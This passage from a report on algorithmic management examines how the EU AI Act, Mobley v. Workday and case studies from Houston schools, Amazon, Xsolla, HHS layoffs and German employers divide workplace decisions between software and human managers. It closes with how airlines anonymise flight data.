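The supplier can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the employer to carry out. It could therefore meet part of its duty with an instruction such as "managers must check the scan log before acting", which leaves the checking to the employer.

Under Article 26, the employer, or deployer, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities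 and suspend use. Breaches of either article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The two articles depend on each other, because a manager who notices a fault needs both controls for stopping the product or reversing its outputs and the authority to use them. Article 26 does not list time, although the British regulator's test makes little sense without it. An employer could send Tom on a course, give him the power to discard flags and still leave him fifteen seconds for each. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether "necessary support" includes enough time.

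An employer can also become a provider, for example by changing a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose a company buys an AI-based process mining tool to find out why invoices are late, then uses it to rank the staff who handle them. The company could take on a provider's duties in addition to its own, including the design duties in Article 14, even though it can't redesign the product.

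Yet the Act may not cover the software that flagged Marta. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Dividing picks by hours and comparing the result with 90 is probably such a rule. If the supplier replaced the median with a machine-learned estimate of what each picker should manage, the duties would apply. Marta could get the same undeserved warning from either version. California's SB 947 handles this better because it covers data analytics as well as AI.

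None of these high-risk duties applies to employers yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has deferred them, reportedly to December 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on suppliers, already well advanced, is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which makes recruitment software. He filed it in February 2023 and did not sue the employers that used the software. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12.55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Another job had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whether or not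 anyone intended it to.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor, and that the discrimination laws cover employers. But those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the supplier uses people or software to perform the function.

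Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, recommended some candidates and rejected others, which was enough for the case to proceed.

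At the hearing, Lin had asked about a supplier that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the supplier weren't liable as an agent, nobody would be. This is the best argument for the agency theory, but it doesn't apply to ordinary cases, where an employer can be liable for disparate impact even if it didn't know the tool was discriminating.

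Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers, and the claim that it meant to discriminate, because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing this. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the software did what Mobley says.

On 16 May 2025, Lin let other applicants join the age claim (District Court, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Preliminary certification only allows the plaintiffs to notify these people, and Workday could later ask the judge to break up the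 group.

Workday argued that the group had no members, because it doesn't recommend anyone. Its customers can switch the features off or ignore them. Lin contrasted this with Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and with its Candidate Skills Match feature, which rates an applicant's fit with a job from "strong" to "low". An applicant rated "low" might count as someone the software didn't recommend, even if the software can't reject anybody by itself.

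The dispute over notice also showed that suppliers may not be free to examine the data they hold. Workday hosts the applications, but its contracts with customers forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. Such clauses protect privacy, but they make it harder for a supplier to find out whether its product works worse for older applicants.

Workday has since tried to narrow the case, mostly without success. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Lin refused to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired after Mobley sued. In January 2026, as HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeal courts have taken. Lin rejected the argument. Bussing, in *What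 the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order of 6 March changed very little. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Workday then failed to get permission to appeal the point immediately.

An order of 22 June 2026 may matter more to suppliers. Workday had argued that, under California's own discrimination law, it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. A plaintiff wouldn't first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

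More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also said that two different companies built the three disputed features with different training data, and that each customer configures them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

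If Workday's customers configured the tools and made all the decisions, as Workday's defence claims, then they, rather than Workday, will have to explain those decisions.

### What a contract can shift

Many suppliers want their terms to say that the output is advisory only and that the customer makes every decision. Such a clause can matter a good deal between the two companies because it affects who pays. But Marta never signed it, so it can't take away any claim she has against her employer. In Mobley's case, the District Court relied on a 1978 Supreme Court decision for the same principle, that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme to somebody else.

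A supplier's promise to cover the employer's losses also has limits. Suppose the warehouse pays €50,000 to settle a claim over wrongful dismissals, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, €12,000. The warehouse then bears at least €38,000 itself. The promise also doesn't prevent further wrong flags.

Whether an "advisory only" disclaimer protects the supplier depends on whether it is true. In the SCHUFA case, European judges looked at how heavily banks relied on the score. Lin looked at what Workday's software did and how the company advertised it, including a claim on its website that it could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Such a claim makes a disclaimer in the contract hard to believe. Gray and Rice also warn suppliers against calling a tool "bias free" or "objective". But a supplier whose product only applies criteria the employer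 chose is in much the same position as a spreadsheet maker, with or without a disclaimer.

Blaming the software does not help employers either. According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5, a law in force since 1 October 2026, expressly bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The contract clauses most useful to an employer concern information. The employer needs to know how the software calculates a score and what the calculation leaves out. It also needs warning of updates, logs it can export, a version to test on its own data, and help answering questions from courts or regulators. If the supplier keeps the formula secret, neither Tom nor anyone above him can learn that the score counts training hours as picking time. An employer that can't get these terms for a tool that affects people's jobs should buy a different one.

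### Who does what inside the company

"The employer" can't look at a scan log, so the duties have to reach particular people. Job titles vary, and in a small firm one person may do several of these jobs:

- The system owner runs the tool and answers for its settings and data. In the warehouse this might be the head of workforce planning.
- The decision owner decides the individual case, as Tom does.
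- A reviewer checks an output or a proposed decision before it takes effect. Tom reviews the flag himself. Elsewhere, a personnel specialist might read each warning first, but if that specialist can only comment, the decision is still the manager's.
- The compliance officer checks the tool and its use against the law and company policy.
- A senior executive accepts the risk of using the tool and pays for the time that review takes.

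The supplier, the employer and the manager watch different things over different periods. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers many outputs together and can lead to a redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

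In a worked example from hiring, applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, so their scores can fall for reasons unrelated to their answers. The hiring manager gets a warning about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently. The only people who can stop the scoring are a technician, who watches for shifts in scores between groups of applicants, and a compliance officer, who decides whether a reported problem is one of fairness.

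This is a sensible division, because a manager with one bad recording has no reason to switch off the system for everyone. But when Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they found that two formally designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. Their example doesn't fully solve this, because everyone intervenes at their own discretion and no fixed error rate obliges anybody to act. Rejected applicants have no way to report a problem, although they may be the only people who know that the transcript is wrong. The example is also an exercise by researchers, so it can't show whether three layers catch more mistakes than one.

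A systemic layer can catch errors that look like oddities to individual managers. Suppose the warehouse company has ten managers who each get forty flags a week, and one flag in twenty is wrong because training wasn't recorded. Each manager sees only two of these flags. The system owner could see all twenty, notice the similar gap in the scans, and correct the formula once. If nobody has that job and the managers fail to catch half of these mistakes, ten people a week get undeserved warnings.

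For the tool that flagged Marta, the company might assign the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | What that person needs | Who shouldn't do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool's use | Operations director, with written advice from the compliance officer | Results of a trial, including how many flags were wrong | The system owner, who may have chosen the product |
| Decide a case | Tom | The scan log, the formula, time, and power to discard a flag without permission | A clerk who only sends out the letters |
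| Stop the system | The system owner or the compliance officer, each without the other's consent | A working off switch and a written trigger | A committee that meets once a quarter |
| Answer an appeal | A manager from another site | Tom's notes, the original records, and power to cancel the warning | Tom |

The trigger could be managers discarding more than half of a month's flags for the same reason. The system owner should then be required to act, because otherwise the two people with access to the switch may each wait for the other. Tom can't stop the system, but he needs a way to report a fault and a date by which someone must reply.

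When a company stops using the tool, it also has to review the decisions already made with it. If it switches off the flags on Friday because the formula is wrong, the warnings from the previous eight weeks are still on file, and a second warning can start a dismissal. Someone has to reopen those warnings. The system owner can find the affected cases, but only Tom and the other managers can say which warnings they would still have given.

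### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes human operators who take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main cases are accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had few chances to practise because of automation. Elish argues that in both cases people blamed the operators for errors that the system's design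 had made likely. Gaube and colleagues cite this work to warn that human overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

The comparison with Tom is inexact because the pilots had only minutes, while Tom can leave a flag until Tuesday. If he had the log and an hour to spare but never asked Marta what happened, he deserves some of the blame, and the crumple zone argument shouldn't excuse him.

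Whether it is fair to name Tom as the decision owner depends on the time, information and authority he is given. Two warehouses might both have policies saying that the manager decides and is accountable. In one, Tom has ten minutes to review forty flags, can't see the formula, and needs a director's permission to discard a recommendation. In the other, he has enough time, access to the records, and the authority to discard a recommendation himself. Both warehouses give Marta the same undeserved warning. The first has made Tom a crumple zone, because he couldn't realistically have found the error, and the policy serves mainly as evidence afterwards that he should have. In the second, Marta and an appeal panel can reasonably ask him why he missed it.

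Naming a decision owner stops a company from telling Marta that nobody decided, but the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggested that it may not make the owner decide more carefully.

American law gives managers some protection. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under two of the main federal discrimination laws. According to the District Court in Mobley's case, one of the Ninth Circuit's reasons was that an employer that has had to pay damages will quickly correct the employee responsible. That makes sense if the supervisor was prejudiced, but correcting the supervisor doesn't solve the problem if the formula was at fault, even though it is still the employer's cheapest option. Lin declined to extend this protection to Workday, partly because customers don't control a supplier as closely as an employer controls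 its staff.

The obvious remedy is for the company to also record who chose to divide by hours worked, who set the threshold at 90 and who attached a written warning to it. If Marta's warning turned out to be wrong, the inquiry would have to question those people as well as Tom, because recording their names wouldn't otherwise change who takes the blame. Executives may not welcome this, since it exposes decisions that used to belong to nobody in particular, and a system owner who fears blame may become slow to change a setting. The company can reduce that fear by treating prompt correction as part of the job.

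## How have employers divided decisions between software and people?

In most documented cases, the employer says a person made the decision, and the dispute is about what that person could see, check or refuse. The best records are of failures, because lawsuits and leaks make documents public. Evidence about arrangements that employers consider successful comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

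### Houston: a score that the employer couldn't check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with its own software. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the method. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the result to sort teachers into five bands, with those below −2 in the lowest.

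Suppose the pupils of two teachers both make 4 points less progress than average. If the standard error is 1.9 for the first teacher and 2.1 for the second, dividing the shortfall by the standard error gives results of about −2.1 and −1.9. Only the first teacher lands in the lowest band, because the estimate for that teacher is slightly more precise.

Formally, people made every dismissal decision. Pupils' results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15, and the rest covered teaching practice and professional conduct. A teacher facing proposed dismissal could question witnesses before a hearing examiner and then address the school board. The district argued that the examiner could ignore the score.

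The district's policies made this hard to believe. In 2012 it added low value-added scores to the reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it classed as "ineffective" based on their scores, and evaluated principals on whether the district met that goal. Judge Stephen Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing examiner would freely disregard the score.

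The teachers also claimed that supervisors had to adjust their ratings of classroom teaching to match the scores. The district denied this, and Smith did not resolve the question. If the teachers were right, a principal's rating would have seemed to confirm a score independently when it only repeated it. California's SB 947 has the same weakness because it lets an employer corroborate a system's output with a manager's evaluation.

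Nobody in the district could check a score. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, and the district neither saw them nor audited the results. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce the scores even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it wouldn't correct an individual teacher's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for everyone at the district's expense, and other teachers' results might change.

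Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their samples. The appeal court held that they should have had a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith applied the same principle to the scores. The US Constitution entitles a public employee with a protected job to know the reasons for a dismissal in enough detail to show any error, but a Houston teacher couldn't show an error in the scores.

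Smith did not find that any score was wrong. Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for personnel decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On this reasoning, a public employer may use a mediocre measure but can't stop people from checking it. The constitutional rule doesn't bind private companies, so a warehouse worker like Marta couldn't rely on it.

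In practice, low scores didn't always lead to teachers leaving. In the three school years to 2014, 20%, 24% and 25% of low-scoring teachers left, far below the district's target of 85%. The hearings were supposed to provide a human check, but they seem to have done little for those who did leave. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts had ended over low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or moved to other posts without a termination hearing.

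The ruling allowed the claim about checking the scores to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's announcement of the settlement, which bars the district from dismissing a teacher over a value-added score that the teacher can't independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said that this ended such dismissals in Houston, since no contractor was willing or able to meet the standard. The district also paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017). SAS kept its methods secret and was not a defendant, so the district alone answered for a score that it had bought but couldn't explain.

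### Amazon: notices that supervisors could stop

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The lawyer was responding to a complaint to the board, a US agency that hears complaints about workers' right to organise. A former worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had complained of being dismissed for legally protected activity. Lecher (2019) published the lawyer's letter in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system*.

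The letter, as quoted by the NZ Herald, also said that a worker would automatically get a termination notice after receiving two final written warnings, or six written warnings in all, within 12 months. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the site for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of the workforce according to CBS News.

Amazon then denied that software dismissed anyone. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company called its own lawyer's statements about the system mistaken. Amazon also said supervisors could override the process. The letter itself described some human involvement. Managers asked each day about unexplained absences from work stations, and could stop a warning if they accepted the explanation.

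The two accounts can both be true, because a system can produce a termination notice without anyone's input and still let a supervisor cancel it. Under such a system, a worker loses the job unless a supervisor steps in, whereas Marta gets a warning only if Tom issues it. Knowing how much the supervisors contributed would require a count of the notices they canceled.

Amazon offered the lack of human judgement in the decision as proof of fairness. If software chose people purely by their rates, no manager could have singled out this worker for complaining or organising. Laws that require a person to decide, by contrast, treat human judgement as a protection. Amazon's argument is weakened by the fact that managers could excuse one worker's absence and not another's.

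The worker withdrew the complaint, so the Board never decided which account was correct. The dispute concerns one warehouse in 2017 and 2018, so it isn't evidence of how Amazon runs its warehouses now.

### Xsolla: a named decision owner who couldn't explain individual cases

Everyone knew who had made the decision when Xsolla, a company that processes payments for video games, fired about 150 employees in August 2021. Its founder, Aleksandr Agapitov, wrote to them that his "big data team" had analysed their activity in email, chats, documents and project software and tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive", according to the translation in Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021). The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* reports that 147 of about 500 people were fired and that the staff hadn't known about the system.

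In an interview that Game World Observer summarised, Agapitov said Xsolla gave each employee a score out of 100 based on 30 measures, such as reading and writing articles on the internal wiki, closing task tickets and taking part in meetings. The company had planned a "digital mirror" to show people their own scores, but hadn't built it.

At a press conference, Agapitov said that the analysis left out time spent in the programs developers use to write and store code (WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth*). He still said he had removed the "worst programmers". A programmer who wrote code all day and rarely opened the wiki could have scored badly because that time wasn't counted, much as Marta scored badly for training a colleague.

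At Xsolla, software ranked the employees, but the number dismissed depended on a budget target. Growth had fallen below 40% a year, and the founder, Agapitov, wanted to cut the pay bill by a tenth. WN Hub's *Xsolla founder on employee ratings and layoffs* describes how he worked up from the bottom of the ranking until the salaries added up to that amount. Roughly 30% of the staff lost their jobs, which means their average salary was only about a third of the company average. If they had earned the average salary, dismissing about 50 people would have been enough.

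Agapitov conceded that the method was imperfect, but said he could talk individually to 50 managers, not to 500 employees. He also argued that the method was less biased than a manager's opinion, an argument similar to Amazon's. But people at Xsolla had chosen the 30 measures and their weights, and an activity score can reflect their preferences, such as Agapitov's belief that written texts are more efficient than presentations.

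Xsolla's CEO, Aleksandr Agapitov, answered for the decision in public, which did some harm to the company's reputation. He maintained that Xsolla hadn't formally dismissed anyone, because it had offered severance pay and help finding new jobs. One programmer sued for reinstatement, back pay and a million roubles in damages (WN Hub's *Former Xsolla programmer sues CEO Aleksandr Agapitov*). Xsolla had a named decision owner with full authority who was willing to talk to the press, but it still couldn't give each of the 147 people an individual reason for the decision.

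### US federal staffing in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services told about 10,000 employees that it was cutting their jobs. Federal agencies rank staff for layoffs on a retention register, where performance is one of four factors. Seven of the employees sued, saying their notices listed lower performance ratings than they had received. Five of them also said the notices misstated their "competitive area", the part of the agency within which employees compete to be kept. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described these allegations in *Jackson v. Kennedy*, where the judge had to assume they were true at that stage of the case.

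According to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*, personnel staff handled most federal layoffs by hand, using spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance. The accuracy of the records matters more here than how advanced the software is, because a wrong rating does the same damage in a spreadsheet as in a statistical model, and the ranking makes the error look official.

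Who made the layoff decisions at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is unclear. *Guidance on Agency RIF and Reorganization Plans*, a February 2025 memorandum from OMB (the White House budget office) and OPM (the government's central personnel office), quotes a presidential order that told agency heads to prepare large-scale layoffs. The decision at HHS therefore formally belonged to its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But the employees allege that OMB, OPM and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, requested and reviewed HHS's personnel records, and that DOGE staff searched them for people to dismiss.

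HHS made the cuts five days after announcing them, although the employees say it knew about errors in the data. They quote Kennedy as saying afterwards that 20% of the cuts would have to be reversed because of mistakes, and that this "was always the plan". If 20% of the 10,000 notices were mistakes, about 2,000 people would have lost their jobs in error and had to wait for the mistakes to be found. One of the seven, who is 68, says she was just short of the five years' service she needed for a lifelong pension.

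HHS disputes this account. It says Kennedy wasn't talking about personnel files and that the errors didn't affect which offices it closed, according to Government Executive's *Laid off HHS employees win judge approval to seek class action suit* (2026). This argument could succeed, because the employees have to prove that a wrong record caused them to lose their jobs. If HHS closed a whole office without looking at anyone's rating, a wrong rating didn't cost anyone in it their job. But that defence would be awkward for an employer, because HHS would have to prove that nobody assessed the employees individually.

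Judge Beryl Howell let most of the case proceed in January 2026 and hasn't decided whether the allegations are true. HHS has withdrawn many of the layoffs, including about 400 at its institute for occupational safety.

Part of the lawsuit relies on a 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act of 1974. The amendment regulates computer matching, in which agencies compare records held in different systems. Before acting against a person on the basis of a match, an agency must independently verify the information, notify the person and let them contest it. An official therefore cannot meet the requirements just by signing off on the match. The employees argue that the agencies broke these requirements.

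To speed up the ranking, OPM developers also rebuilt AutoRIF, a decades-old Pentagon layoff program, as a web tool meant to list people for layoffs much faster than staff could by hand. Kunkler (2025), in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, notes that the original program was meant to assist human decision-makers. The reports describe a planned release and don't show that any agency used the new version. If one did, it would have had less time to find wrong ratings before layoff notices went out.

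Authority was unclear in another federal project. In February 2025, federal employees received an email asking for five things they had done in the past week. Musk posted that he would treat silence as a resignation. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cited three unnamed sources who said a language model would read the answers and judge whether each person's work was essential. Musk replied that no such model was needed and that the email only checked whether employees "had a pulse" (uPolitics). OPM's message didn't mention resignation, and several agencies told their staff not to answer (CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*).

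An employee who got this email couldn't know whether a supervisor, OPM, Musk or a program would judge the answer. It is still unclear whether a model ever judged anyone. FedScoop reports that OPM later stopped collecting the answers and left performance management to the agencies.

The evidence about OPM's internal controls is better. The OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) audited the system that sent such emails and found that OPM had overridden its own controls to email the whole workforce quickly, and had no procedures for handling sensitive information in the replies. In a separate case, Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports an October 2026 ruling on access to personnel data. In both cases OPM had rules and broke them, which wouldn't be apparent from the rules alone.

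### German companies: arrangements that employers call successful

Some employers are content with how they divide decisions between software and people. For *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) surveyed 410 personnel managers in Germany in February 2025. They also interviewed 14 people, including managers, software developers and campaigners, and held three group discussions with advisers and representatives of works councils and their public-sector equivalents. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German trade unions, paid for the research.

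Personnel managers often told them that software may screen applicants or make recommendations but that people take the final decision. Kalff and Simbeck read this both as an ethical position and as a response to legal requirements. Three of the arrangements they describe show how differently it can work:

- At a digital services company, software transcribes job interviews, summarises them and helps to prepare a scorecard for each candidate. The head of recruiting says this lets interviewers give candidates their full attention.
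- A pharmaceutical company uses software to predict how careers might develop, and to match employees with training, projects, mentors and vacancies.
- A supplier of shift-planning software forecasts demand, such as the number of patients or shoppers, and proposes rosters that take account of qualifications, preferences and legal limits.

The recruiting arrangement works well when the interviewer reads the summary, because they heard the candidate and can notice errors. Houston's hearing examiners had no independent knowledge of how SAS had calculated a score. A senior manager who wasn't at the interview and has fifty other summaries to read also lacks the interviewer's advantage.

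The pharmaceutical company's tool resembles the training tool that Gray and Rice describe, so its mistakes usually do little harm, as long as someone keeps track of the people who never receive an offer.

The shift-planning supplier deliberately keeps personal data out of its forecasts, which reduces its obligations under data protection law and in talks with works councils. That limit is sensible for predicting how many nurses a ward needs, but the roster still has to name individual nurses, so someone has to be accountable for who works each shift.

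The employers mainly measure success by efficiency, which can improve without any improvement in decisions about staff. Kalff and Simbeck asked managers to rank their organisations' reasons for using AI, and the managers put efficiency, lower costs and simpler processes highest. At one software company, a chatbot and other tools took over the work of clerks, whose jobs disappeared. The head of personnel didn't think this was regrettable.

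The study contains little evidence on whether managers use their own judgement when they make the final decision. Its survey figures are managers' reports about their own organisations, and Kalff and Simbeck did not measure how often managers rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to. Many personnel managers also said they had limited technical knowledge and were worried about opaque systems, so they may well make the final decision without being able to question the recommendation.

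The survey does show a gap between policy and practice in the informal use of AI tools. Of the 410 managers, 183 said that such use occurred, whatever the employer's policy and whether or not it provided its own tools. Some of this is surely harmless, such as rewording a job advertisement. But if a manager pastes appraisal notes into a private chatbot account and asks who should get a promotion, the file will show an ordinary human decision, and the company won't know that there was a tool to audit.

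Germany gives works councils a say over any technology that can monitor employees' performance or behaviour, and councils often use this power to demand transparency and strict oversight. This means people examine a system before it affects anyone, a check that Houston and Xsolla lacked. A consultant to works councils told Kalff and Simbeck that global companies increasingly avoid these negotiations by moving personnel work to affiliates or service centres elsewhere. Some companies also play down a tool's use of AI.

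The evidence from elsewhere in Europe is similar but less detailed. People whom De Micheli and colleagues interviewed for the European Parliament said that algorithmic management works best when workers are involved early, the design is transparent, and there is training and meaningful human oversight. These are opinions, and the same study found that employers often introduce such systems without adequate consultation. It also found that workplaces with unions often have more algorithmic management, so unions evidently don't keep it out. Large firms also use more of it, which may explain part of the link.

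### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases by what the decision owner could see, how hard it was to override the software or the ranking, and whether anyone examined the system as a whole. Several entries are partly inferred.

| Case | Could the decision owner see the underlying data? | Did overriding carry a cost? | Did anyone review the whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston schools | No, and neither could the district | Yes, since the district judged principals on how many low scorers left | No, the district didn't audit the scores |
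| Amazon, Baltimore | Partly, since managers could ask workers about absences | Some effort, since a supervisor had to step in | Amazon reviewed its performance standards four times a year, but a check for wrong notices isn't documented |
| Xsolla | Yes, since its own team built the ranking | Yes, since sparing one person meant cutting another to meet the budget | Only the team that built it, as far as is known |
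| HHS layoffs | Yes, but the records were allegedly wrong | Yes, since corrections would have delayed the cuts | Reportedly a weekend of checks beforehand, and now a court |
| German companies | Varies, and many managers find the systems opaque | Not measured | Works councils in some companies, usually before introduction |

Houston differs from the other cases because its principals had no access to the data behind the scores. They couldn't have checked a score even with unlimited time, so more training or a longer deadline wouldn't have helped. Xsolla had all its own data and HHS had its own personnel files, but neither used them to check each case before acting. Even when reviewers have access to the data, the employer still has to give them time to check it.

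Overriding the software had a different drawback in each place. It could affect a principal's own evaluation in Houston, and it took effort in Baltimore. At Xsolla, Agapitov had to reach a fixed sum, so if he had spared a well-paid programmer, he would have had to go further up the list and remove somebody else, perhaps several people with lower salaries.

Relative rankings make this problem common. Houston compared teachers with a statewide average, and HHS's register ranked colleagues against each other, so correcting one person's record could worsen another's position. Marta's manager can clear her flag without warning anyone else, but a manager with a quota has to warn someone in her place and so has reason to prefer not to find mistakes. An employer that wants honest reviews should therefore not set the number of dismissals before anyone has read the files.

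Review of the whole system has the least evidence of any feature. The Houston teachers claimed that those who taught English learners or high-achieving pupils risked lower scores (Education Week, 2017). Someone could have tested this claim by examining scores across all the schools. At Xsolla, an analyst could have noticed that the ranking ignored programmers' main tools.

These cases can't show how often employers get the division right. The Houston and HHS cases became public because people sued, Amazon's because of a letter in a labour dispute, and Xsolla's because an email leaked and the company's founder kept giving interviews. An employer whose managers discard mistaken flags from the software would not attract lawsuits or news coverage. The German interviewees were chosen for their expertise, and the employers among them had reason to describe their systems favourably.

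The evidence also varies in strength. The Houston ruling rests on the district's own documents and admissions, while the HHS lawsuit so far rests on allegations and the German accounts rest on what managers say about themselves. The failures come from the United States and Russia, while the more satisfied employers are in Germany, so differences in labour law could explain much of the contrast.

However, a few cases can disprove a general claim. In Houston, a hearing before a person didn't ensure that anyone could check the score, and at Xsolla, naming a decision owner didn't ensure that employees got individual reasons. To establish that an arrangement works, researchers would have to choose employers before knowing the outcome, then count how many recommendations managers rejected and how many of the rejected ones were wrong.

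## How is operational data kept from being used against individuals?

An organization can prevent people from losing their jobs over a faulty measure by keeping it out of decisions about individuals entirely. This is hard because the data that explains a slow process usually also records who did each step.

Suppose Marta's warehouse buys a process mining tool to find out why heavy goods leave late. Six months later, Tom is preparing for a disciplinary meeting with another picker and asks the analyst for anything useful. The analyst filters the log by that picker's user number and sends Tom a chart of her slowest hours. Nobody at the company had decided to use the tool for discipline, but no rule or setting prevented it.

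The chart is poor evidence against an individual picker, since errors that hardly matter across thousands of orders can badly distort one person's figures. Using it this way also gives the other pickers a reason to hide delays once they hear about it, so the company learns less about why the heavy goods are late.

Under the purpose limitation principle in European data protection law, an employer must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. But a purpose as broad as "improving operations and managing performance" rules out very little. The purpose has to be narrow, and the employer needs some means of enforcing it, a problem airlines have worked on for decades.

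### How airlines monitor flights without naming pilots

Flight data monitoring means routinely analysing recordings from ordinary flights to find risks before they cause an accident. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. **Recording.** Equipment on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, roll angle and rate of descent, most of them once a second. Some recorders capture more than 2,000 different measurements.
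2. **Removal of names.** During initial processing, the airline hides anything that could identify the crew.
3. **Detection.** Software compares the measurements with limits that the airline has set, such as a descent of more than 1,000 feet per minute on approach, and marks each breach as an event.
4. **Review.** A team from the airline and the pilots' group checks whether the event is real. An aircraft can seem to be off course, for example, when it is only switching to a parallel runway.
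5. **Contact.** If the team needs to know more, a gatekeeper can find out who was flying and speak to them.
6. **Corrective action.** The airline changes its training, procedures or equipment, then watches the data to see whether the change worked.

The pilots' association typically chooses a serving captain as the gatekeeper. This person can identify a crew only for a limited time, and nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, advises against appointing as gatekeeper any manager who can hire, fire or discipline.

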